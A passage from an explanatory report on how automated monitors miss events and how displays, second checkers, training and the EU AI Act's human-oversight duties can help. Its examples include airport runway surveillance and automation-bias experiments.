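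None of these steps created a requirement. In *LGA Lesson*, the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions asked why the FAA had issued a press release in May instead of proposing a rule. A Senate bill introduced in August would set up a task force on driver training and let airports spend existing federal funds on safety technology. As described by Walsh (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Airport Surface Safety*, the bill would not require airports to fit transponders either.

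A missing transponder matters more at airports with cheaper surface surveillance. Forty-four busy US airports have systems like LaGuardia's, which can still show a vehicle without a transponder as an unnamed blue diamond that a controller can ask about. The FAA is giving another 220 airports a cheaper system under its Surface Awareness Initiative, and had installed the 100th by September 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Deploys 100th Surface Surveillance System in ATC Modernization Push*). The cheaper system tracks vehicles by their transponder broadcasts, so a vehicle without a transponder does not appear at all, and the controller sees nothing on the display to ask about.

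Equipping nearly every vehicle should greatly reduce the total risk, but controllers will then be less ready for the rare unequipped one, just as radiologists are less ready for a missed cancer when their software seldom misses any. The unequipped vehicle might be a fire engine from the nearby town, called in for a large emergency when the tower is busiest.

### When two sensors fail together

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose two sensors each miss one vehicle in ten. If their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle only 1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, that blinds both at once. If *c* is the chance of the shared cause and *q* is the chance that either sensor misses a vehicle without it, both miss with probability

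*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*².

Here *c* is 5% and *q* is about 5.3%, so both sensors miss the vehicle together about 5.3% of the time, more than five times as often as independent sensors would. Improving each sensor separately can't bring this figure below 5%. That requires removing the shared cause or using a sensor it doesn't affect.

Radar and transponders make a good pair for this reason. Heavy rain weakens radar echoes but has little effect on a transponder's broadcast from across the airfield. Interference with satellite navigation can corrupt the broadcast position but not the echo. The two are less independent once their data reach the same tracking software, where a fault can corrupt both.

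Replacing a sensor is different from adding one. In August 2026 the FAA installed a new surface radar at Newark. CBS News' *Newark Airport getting new safety technology to prevent runway incidents* describes the radar as part of a broader modernisation, and Revell's (2026) *Major US airport getting new tech to prevent runway incidents* says it replaced 30-year-old technology. A newer radar may break down less often and detect more, but it can still share the old one's blind spots.

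The designer must also decide what the display should do when the sensors disagree. Suppose each of two sensors detects 90% of real objects and produces ten false ones a day, and their errors are independent. A display that shows anything either sensor reports will include 99% of real objects, but also about 20 false ones a day. A display that shows only what both report will leave out nearly all the false objects, but also 19% of the real ones. The software at Dallas/Fort Worth compromised by requiring support from a second radar only for doubtful reports. The display could also show the disagreement to the controller, though this takes up space and attention.

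### Runway lights that need only one track

Runway entrance lights are red lights in the pavement where a taxiway meets a runway. The surveillance system operates them without controllers, switching them on when an aircraft is about to land or is moving fast along the runway, and off just before the aircraft passes or once it has slowed down.

The tower's alert rule needs tracks for both the aircraft and the vehicle to warn of a conflict. The lights need only the aircraft's track, because the vehicle's driver will see them. Suppose the system has a good track of 99% of landing aircraft but only 50% of the vehicles that might cross in front of them. If aircraft and vehicle tracking are independent, the tower can get an alert for at most 49.5% of conflicts, while the lights will be red for 99%.

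The lights come on for every landing, even if nobody is waiting to cross. This does little harm, because a red light on an empty taxiway does not interrupt anyone. False aircraft tracks are more troublesome, because they can stop traffic for no reason and lead drivers to doubt the lights. The runway may not be clear when the lights are off, since the system may have failed to track an aircraft. Crossing always requires the controller's permission, even when the lights are off.

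The lights work only if drivers stop at red even when a controller has cleared them to go. At LaGuardia the lights were red, and the truck drove past them. When a clearance conflicts with a red light, the safe response is to stop and ask. The lights also can't help a landing crew if a vehicle is already on the runway.

The FAA's 2025 bulletin recommends another warning that tracks only the vehicle and needs no information about aircraft. A unit in the vehicle compares its position with a map and sounds an alarm when the driver is near or inside a protected area. It works at airports with no tower. However, the alarm also sounds when the runway is empty and the driver has permission to cross, so a driver who crosses many times a day may come to ignore it.

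| Warning | What it must track | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Tower conflict alert | The aircraft and the vehicle | Controller |
| Runway entrance lights | The aircraft | Driver or pilot waiting to enter |
| In-vehicle runway alarm | The vehicle | Driver |
| Cockpit runway alert | The pilot's own aircraft and the other aircraft or vehicle | Pilots |

### Alerts in the cockpit and the fire truck

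An alert in the tower helps a pilot only after the controller has noticed it, decided what to do and found a gap on the radio. An alert in the cockpit avoids this delay. Honeywell's SURF-A software compares the aircraft's position with broadcasts from other traffic and warns pilots of a possible collision on the runway. It runs on warning equipment that many airliners already carry, according to Honeywell Aerospace (2026).

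According to Honeywell Aerospace, pilots hear the warning and see the words "Traffic on runway" about 30 seconds before a predicted impact and again at about 15 seconds. The company expects FAA certification on several Boeing aircraft to begin in late 2026 and continue into 2027. Aeromexico plans to install the software on more than 100 aircraft.

The best evidence so far for Honeywell's software is a re-enactment of a 2023 incident at Austin, where a FedEx aircraft nearly landed in fog on a Southwest jet that the controller could not see. AviationPros' *This New Tech Could Help Prevent Future Runway Crashes* describes a test flight that recreated the incident in a Boeing 757, and reports that the software would have given the FedEx pilots an extra 28 seconds. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers just over a nautical mile in that time. But Austin is a favourable case, because the Southwest jet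 was already on the runway and broadcasting its position. One successful re-enactment also doesn't show how often the software would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic.

A vehicle that enters the runway at the last moment is much harder to warn about. At LaGuardia, the truck received its clearance only about 20 seconds before the impact, so software could not have predicted the collision 30 seconds ahead. At 15 seconds, the truck had been moving for about two seconds, and software could hardly have told that it would not stop at the line. The truck also had no transponder. Even when a vehicle has one, its signal may not reach the cockpit directly, because airliners generally receive these broadcasts on 1,090 MHz, and a ground station has to relay those sent on 978 MHz.

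Cockpit alerts depend on transponder broadcasts. If an airport's tower depends on them too, a cockpit alert adds a second alarm without adding an independent sensor, and both systems miss a vehicle whose transponder is dead.

Phoenix plans to study the same alerts in ground vehicles at three airports, according to *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 7 October 2026). The in-vehicle tests are due between October and the end of 2026, according to a summary in CAPA's *uAvionix Corporation launches Surface Ops for airport vehicle operators*. Alerts in vehicles seem a better match for the failure at LaGuardia, where the people in the truck did not at first realise that the controller's order to stop was meant for them. A truck at low speed can also stop within a few metres, while an aircraft that has just touched down has few options. The study should record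 how often the alert sounds when nothing is wrong.

### Marking the symbols to doubt

A tracker usually has more information about its uncertainty than the display shows. It records when it last detected each object, but the symbol often looks the same whether that was one second or ten seconds ago. A display could fade the symbol as the last detection gets older, or draw a circle around everywhere the object could have gone. A vehicle that can do 30 mph could be up to 220 feet from its last detected position after five seconds. If the circle reaches the runway, the controller knows to look out of the window or call the driver.

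Marking every doubtful track would clutter the screen. Suppose a radar follows 50 objects and detects each on 80% of its sweeps. If the display marks a track after one missed sweep, about ten tracks will be marked at any moment, and controllers will learn to ignore the marks. If it waits for three misses in a row, the average falls to 0.4, so marks are rare enough to deserve attention. On a radar that sweeps once a second, this takes only about three seconds.

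These marks cannot help with an object that never got a track. To see one, the controller needs the raw echoes, shown either beside the processed picture or faintly beneath it. Raw echoes would show an untracked truck as a blob with no symbol, but they also include the clutter from grass, buildings and rain that the processor filters out. A button that shows the echoes for a few seconds avoids most of this clutter, but the controller has to suspect something before pressing it.

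Areas without coverage are easier to mark when they are permanent. A display could shade the ground behind a hangar, or a region where someone has switched off an alert, as at Guam. Rain and faults change the coverage from hour to hour, so a fixed map isn't enough. Engineers can place reflectors or transponders at known positions and check that the system still detects them. If it stops detecting one near the edge of coverage, the display can shade that area. A successful check shows only that the system can detect the test object. In rain, it may still detect a good reflector but miss a small vehicle.

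### A sign that the monitor is working

Many systems have a green light or a moving clock to show that they are working. What an operator can conclude from such an indicator depends on which part of the system it tests. A moving clock may show only that the screen is updating. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed only that its alarm program was running, not that it was processing alarms.

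A better test feeds a known event into the start of the system and checks that an alert comes out at the end. If FirstEnergy had sent a test alarm through its system every ten minutes, staff could have learned of the failure within about ten minutes instead of 88. The test should start as close to the sensor as possible, because it doesn't check anything before its starting point. For a camera, that might mean moving a target in front of the lens instead of feeding a stored picture to the software.

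Frequent tests would overwhelm an operator who had to acknowledge each one. In the earlier camera example, one test per hour on each of 100 cameras would produce 2,400 test alerts a day, more than twice the number of other alerts. Software should check the test results and alert the operator only when a test fails. That software can fail too, so the screen should show the time of the last successful test, which will stop updating if the tests stop.

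An indicator that a monitor is working can also give false reassurance. An operator may read a green light as "nothing is happening" when it means only "the test passed". A camera tested every hour with a large target at five metres can pass every test and still miss a handgun at 40 metres. A label such as "last test detected at 14:20" is less likely to mislead than "area secure".

### The Delft experiment on faulty sensors

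*Ecological Interface Design* (Bijsterbosch, 2015), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether a display could help people find an aircraft that was reporting a false position. Sixteen students and researchers controlled simulated air traffic at three times normal speed. A radar picture showed the aircraft in their correct positions. A separate diagram used the positions the aircraft broadcast to show which speeds and headings would bring a chosen aircraft into conflict with others.

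Each nearby aircraft appears in the diagram as a triangular forbidden zone, which is narrower the farther away the aircraft is. If aircraft must stay five nautical miles apart, the triangle's angle is 2 arcsin(5/*d*), where *d* is the distance to the other aircraft in nautical miles.

In the faulty scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles from its true one, an error that earlier studies had found in real equipment. If an aircraft 15 miles away appears to be 22.5 miles away, its zone narrows from 39 degrees to 26, which an attentive person might notice. At 45 miles, the same error narrows the zone from 13 degrees to 11. Bijsterbosch found in preliminary tests that faults at long distances were practically impossible to see.

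The software used the diagram to suggest how to resolve conflicts. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, after which the software carried it out anyway. In a faulty scenario, three of the four suggestions would have steered an aircraft into a new conflict.

Half the participants had a display that linked the two pictures. Moving the mouse over an aircraft highlighted its zone in the diagram, and clicking on a zone showed which aircraft had caused it. The other half had to work out these connections themselves.

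People with the links identified the faulty aircraft significantly more often, in both simple traffic (*p* = 0.027) and complex traffic (*p* = 0.022). According to participants' comments, both groups noticed that something was wrong, but those with the links were better able to say which aircraft was responsible. This is useful because a controller who knows only that something on the display is wrong has to doubt every symbol.

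It is less clear that the links led to better decisions. Participants who had them rejected more of the bad suggestions, but the thesis reports no significant difference. For complex traffic, it gives a test statistic of 4.000 and a *p*-value of 0.406, but in a comparison of two groups that statistic corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.046, which would be just significant. With eight people in each group, the result is uncertain whichever *p*-value is correct. Bijsterbosch also notes that some participants could not find a correct alternative in time.

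Conditions in the experiment were also unusually favourable to checking. The instructions told participants to compare each suggestion with the radar picture, and faults were common. Working controllers might go for months without seeing such a fault and check less carefully. The radar was always right, so participants knew which source to believe. Some participants who encountered faults early became reluctant to accept any suggestions, even in scenarios without faults. A display that makes faults easier to see may therefore also make people reject good advice.

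### Alerts in grades

A yes-or-no alert hides how sure the monitor is. A likelihood alarm has two or more grades, such as "possible" and "probable", so that an operator can check the stronger alerts first. Suppose the camera system divides its 1,090 alerts as follows:

| Grade | Alerts | Real events | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Possible | 990 | 30 | 3% |

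An operator with time for only 300 checks would find about 25 real events by choosing alerts at random. The same operator would find about 66 by checking every probable alert and spending the remaining time on possible ones. An operator who never checked possible alerts would miss 30 of the 90 events the monitor detected. Grading alerts does not help operators find the ten events that raised no alert.

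Experiments with graded alarms have given mixed results. In the experiment with student pilots and a traffic display, Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, did find benefits for people who handled alarms while doing another task. Participants trusted graded alarms more than yes-or-no alarms and did better on both tasks with them. They judged alarms more accurately with either system when they could check them against the raw data, but this checking hurt their other task only with yes-or-no alarms. Graded alarms therefore seem more useful for helping a busy person decide what to check than for replacing checking.

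The grades also have to reflect how likely the monitor is to be right. A monitor can report high confidence and be wrong, especially about objects unlike those its designers tested it on.

A possible collision may deserve attention before a probable equipment fault because it could do more harm. Hah, Hallman and Williams (2017), in *NextGen Air Traffic Control and Technical Operations Alarms and Alerts Evaluation*, recommend using the most noticeable signals for the greatest dangers, reserving red for alarms, making each sound distinct, and keeping alerts from obscuring other information on the display. The silent runway warning at Haneda is an example of a serious alert that was too easy to overlook.

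This advice is sensible but largely untested. It draws on existing standards and the opinions of six supervisory controllers, who thought aloud while looking at pictures of alerts. The researchers proposed measuring response times and errors in a realistic simulation. They also cite an earlier survey of technical staff, who complained of alarms that sounded alike, were hard to locate and continued after someone had acknowledged them. Adding more grades and sounds could make these problems worse.

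An alert can also include the evidence for it. A camera alert might open a few seconds of video from before and after the detection, and a conflict alert might show which sensor produced each track, as the colours on the West African display did. But if the monitor crops the image tightly, the operator may see the shape that the software misidentified without the surroundings that would explain it. The operator needs a quick way to open the rest of the data.

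### A ranked list instead of thousands of alerts

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University stopped using alert thresholds. The group monitors up to five million data points a day, such as counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Its reviewers look for outbreaks and data errors.

The group first tried an alert for any value that differed too much from recent ones. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, and the reviewers abandoned them and went back to inspecting the data by hand. They relied on intuition and what they had heard on the news, and missed important events, especially in smaller regions. Combining alerts into batches did not solve the problem, partly because related changes can occur at different times. Deaths, for instance, usually rise after cases do.

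On a day with few interesting alerts, the reviewers could not tell whether it had been calm or somebody had set the thresholds badly.

The new system scores each value by how far it is from what the method predicts, and lists the data series with the most unusual values first. Reviewers work down the list and stop when the rows no longer seem worth their time. Each row opens a graph that can also show neighbouring regions or the larger region the data belong to, so reviewers can see whether a jump is local. The list is also useful on a quiet day, because it shows that even the highest scores are low.

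In a three-month evaluation, reviewers using the full system recorded events 54 times as fast as with manual inspection. This figure does not compare the system with the thousands of alerts, which the reviewers had already stopped using. The full system was about five times as fast as a simpler version of the ranked list without most of the new tools, or six times according to the paper's conclusion. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a ranked list at all.

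Some of the increase in events recorded per minute also comes from easier paperwork. One reviewer had previously spent much time scrolling, sorting and documenting. A quicker form would raise the rate even if nobody became better at recognising outbreaks. Reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before, but not all of them were equally important. Only three reviewers did the work, and reviewers had helped to design the system.

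The evaluation did not measure how many events the reviewers missed. A list has no alert threshold, but the point where a reviewer stops reading has the same effect. Someone who reads 50 rows will miss an event in row 51, which may be that low because the method scores that kind of event badly. Reviewers can filter the list by region, which makes them more likely to notice events in small places, but they can also filter out something they wrongly consider unimportant.

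## What do second checkers, training and rules add?

A clearer display helps only if somebody looks at it properly, so organisations add a second checker, training or rules. There is stronger evidence that these measures help with false alarms and wrong advice than with misses.

### Two people watching one monitor

Two checkers, like two sensors, work best together when their failures are independent. But people know when a colleague is also checking, and this can change how hard they look. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* links social loafing to work in which nobody can tell who contributed what, or in which one person only repeats what another has done. Loafing is also more likely when the colleague is good at the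 job, because there seems little point in looking for faults that the colleague will catch anyway.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured the effect in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) with 36 people who ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants had two other tasks while they supervised an automated system that made 144 diagnoses of the plant's reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings. Some participants thought they alone were responsible for these checks, and others thought the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses.

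People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85. Together, partners covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one of them checked. Two people working independently, each as hard as someone alone, would have covered about 137, so loafing roughly halved the possible gain. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but with so few participants this is weak evidence that a second person adds nothing. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners checked slightly less. Both groups reported similar motivation, so a staff survey would probably not have revealed the difference in checking.

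The automation in that experiment never failed, but Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which it did. Participants who had a partner and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Pairs of them did no better than one person alone. Participants who had a partner but expected individual feedback after the experiment checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals.

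A 25% loss does not always cancel the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone finds a share *s* of failures, and each member of a pair finds 0.75*s* independently, the pair finds

1 − (1 − 0.75*s*)².

This is greater than *s* as long as *s* is below about 89%, so loafing of this size cancels the gain from a second checker only when one person would have found nearly everything alone. If one person finds 40% of failures, a loafing pair still finds 51%.

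Adding a second person did not significantly reduce missed events in a simulated flight task that Skitka's team described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The study compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events that needed a response, and participants missed 1.85 of them on average. If two people missed events independently at that rate, both would miss only about 0.6 of the six. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, reached the same conclusion about crews and individuals.

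The co-pilots in these crews, however, also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A parallel NASA study used professional pilots, but all of them flew in two-person crews, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped.

Adding still more people may make checking less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan in which each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews can do worse. An alert that goes to fifteen people, as at Kenwood, may therefore get less careful attention than one that goes to two.

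### A second judgement or a second signature

When two baggage screeners or two radiologists check the same item, they often work one after the other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes 2024 experiments in which participants searched 320 noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. One image in ten contained an E. The second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks in the first experiment, but in the second experiment could see marks and believed that a colleague had made them.

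| | One person | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Marks hidden:** targets found | 40% | 71% |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Total time per image | 8.0 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| **Marks visible:** targets found in the last 80 images | 36% | 67% |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Total time per image | 7.6 seconds | 16.0 seconds |

In both experiments, pairs of inspectors found far more targets than inspectors working alone. Single inspectors missed most targets, so a second inspector had many left to find. But the pairs also spent about twice as long on each image. Neither experiment gave one person twice the time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the second person and how much from the extra time.

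A script made the visible marks. It marked every target correctly in the first 240 images and nothing in the last 80. Second inspectors who saw these marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last 80 images they found an average of 3.05 of the nine targets, close to the 3.21 found by people working alone. They may have noticed that the marks had stopped, because unlike the other groups, they did not search less towards the end.

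Second checkers did worse when they had other work to do. The same article summarises two experiments from 2022 in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who could see a highly reliable first checker's ratings cut their own checking substantially, while those who could not see them did not. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

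These results are more favourable than earlier findings. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare and concluded that none showed two people to be better than one at detecting errors. Most of the studies were of only fair quality, and the review predates the 2024 experiments. A second checker probably helps most when the task is hard, the two people judge separately and neither is busy with something else.

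A second reviewer helps much less if they usually sign off on the first reviewer's decision without judging the alert themselves. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly dismiss 10% of real alerts. If both judge every alert independently, they will both dismiss only 1% of the real ones. If the second reviewer independently judges only one alert in five and otherwise signs whatever the first decided, the record will show two names on every decision, but the pair will still dismiss 8.2% of real alerts, which is only slightly better than one reviewer alone.

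The rate of disagreement can help show whether the second reviewer is judging the alerts or just signing off on them. Two reviewers with these error rates should disagree on 18% of real alerts if both judge them, but on only 3.6% if the second mostly signs off. If they almost never disagree, both reviewers could be excellent, or the second could be signing without checking. A manager could find out which by giving the second reviewer a few cases that the first has deliberately marked wrong.

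### Who looks first?

The same choice arises when a person checks a monitor. An operator can judge the raw data before seeing the monitor's output, see both together, or see only the alerts.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards. In half of the conditions, a robot arm had supposedly inspected the boards first and marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but in the last 80 it missed five of the 24 defects. Students who saw its marks found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2, so those with the robot missed about twice as many.

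Both groups moved the viewing window over almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. A supervisor who checked how much of each image they had opened would have seen nothing wrong. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. The robot kept marking most of the defects, whereas the scripted colleague had stopped marking entirely, so the students working with the robot had less reason to suspect that it had missed any.

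Asking people for their own judgement before they see the monitor's might prevent this, but it can also make them ignore good advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this approach in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing an AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not make the task take longer. The approach therefore makes most sense where the monitor's misses are serious and its correct alerts are easy to recognise once someone points them out.

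Research on pairs of radiologists weakly supports the same conclusion. In one mammogram study cited in the 2024 article, second readers who did not know the first reader's result were marginally better at detecting cancers than those who did, but they also raised slightly more false alarms. Hiding the first result may also make the second check slower. In the 2024 experiments, second inspectors who could see marks worked about a fifth faster than first inspectors, while those who could not see marks took about as long as everyone else.

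Showing people only the alerts saves the most time, but it means they can't catch anything the monitor misses. A hospital that let an AI dismiss low-risk mammograms, as in the earlier example, would have to weigh the cancers that only radiologists find against those that only the AI finds. Nobody can watch everything the camera system records, so the practical choice is how many unflagged clips to sample.

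### Training with failures

People who have only seen a monitor work well may not believe that it can fail, even if they are told it can. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether seeing failures would be more convincing than a warning. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others heard only that it could make mistakes.

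Participants who had experienced failures in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least, but many people who checked too little did not make this mistake, so more checking does not translate directly into fewer errors. The training also concerned diagnoses that the aid had announced, and operators who learn to question these may not have learned to search when the aid announces nothing.

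Skitka measured both kinds of error after three kinds of training. One group of students were told they could verify the automated aid's instructions, and another that they must. A third group also had to verify them, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, which makes them miss unannounced events and follow wrong instructions. The aid gave six wrong instructions during the flights.

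| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, with an explanation of both errors | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training, though students who heard it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. It had no significant effect on omission errors. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, which made no difference to either kind of error.

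One likely reason is that an instruction from the aid reminds people to check it, but nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event. Training people to catch misses would probably mean teaching them a habit that does not depend on alerts, such as looking at the raw data at set times. Skitka did not test this. Such a habit would take attention away from the operator's other work, which in these experiments included keeping a moving target centred.

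### Making people accountable

Feeling accountable seems to matter more than being told that one is. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of computerised aircraft simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This does not prove that the feeling caused the checking, because careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

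The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. So if an organisation asks operators afterwards whether they checked the raw data, their answers may be honest but wrong.

The individual feedback in Cymek's 2018 experiments worked better, perhaps because participants expected someone to measure their own monitoring. A workplace cannot easily give such feedback on misses, because nobody knows which ones occurred. It can give feedback on planted tests, where the right answer is known, or on how often an operator opens the raw data. The second measure is limited, because the circuit-board experiment showed that people can open everything and still overlook defects.

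Targets and managers can also discourage checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits, but many issued them without a proper review because management set targets for volume. In Poland, employment advisers were formally allowed to overrule software that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. More training for the reviewers would have done little to fix either problem.

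The inspection experiments offer little support for rotating staff within an hour, although rotation is a common remedy for tired eyes. In the first of the 2024 experiments, people spent 8.8 seconds on an image at the start and 6.9 by the end, but their detection rate did not fall significantly. The result could be different over a full shift.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Gaube and colleagues say its purpose is to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The companies that develop or sell these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults and unexpected results, interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign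 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Skitka gave her third group a similar explanation, which reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged. Requiring awareness is therefore reasonable, but it is unlikely to make operators find what the monitor missed.

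EDPS adds that overseers need enough time to review a decision and must not fear the consequences of overruling the system. It also warns against using human oversight to justify deploying a poor system.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

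The Act does not require two-person confirmation in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This could be a large exception, since police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems. The word "separately" suggests that each person must make their own judgement, rather than one signing off on the other's. However, the Act does not say that the second person must be unable to see the first person's answer, and its preamble says that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

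Requiring two people to agree reduces false identifications but causes more misses. Suppose the camera system from the earlier example makes 90 correct identifications of wanted people and 1,000 false ones. One reviewer who confirms 95% of the correct identifications and 10% of the false ones would pass about 86 correct and 100 false. If two such reviewers judged independently and both had to agree, they would pass about 81 correct and ten false. The share of confirmed identifications that are correct would rise from 46% to 89%. The extra misses are worth accepting if a false identification could lead to an innocent person's arrest. But the reviewers never see the ten wanted people the system failed to recognise.

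None of these oversight duties applies yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including remote biometric identification. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Duties that could bring a miss to light

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI report, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies the system's results over many cases and has it retrained or redesigned. Systemic oversight could reveal misses that an operator never sees, and several duties in the AI Act could create or use the records it needs.

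| Duty | Who has it | Misses it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | The organisation using the system | Those in the logs, if the logs include cases without an alert |
| Monitor the system in use and tell the provider about risks | The organisation using the system | Those that staff happen to discover |
| Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | The provider | Potentially many, if the data include unflagged cases |
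| Report serious incidents to the authorities | The provider | Those that led to serious harm |

Incident reporting has the clearest deadlines. A provider generally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if somebody may have died because of it, and 2 days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A missed detection can count as a serious incident, because the definition includes harm that a malfunction causes indirectly. But someone first has to connect the harm to a system that did nothing at the time, and a miss that harmed nobody need not be reported.

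The duty to collect performance data is more promising because it applies even when no harm has occurred. A provider could meet it by having people check a random sample of unflagged cases or by comparing the system with a second source, though the Act does not specifically require either. A provider that collected only its customers' corrections of alerts would learn much about false alarms but almost nothing about misses.

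For example, the logging rules for remote biometric identification require the log to include at least the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data for searches that led to a match. They do not require it to include the faces that the system failed to match, and any missed person would be among those. Keeping those faces would make a later search possible, but it would also mean storing pictures of many people whom nobody is looking for. Testing the system with volunteers who agree to join the database and walk past the cameras would give an estimate of the miss rate without intruding on everyone else's privacy in this way.
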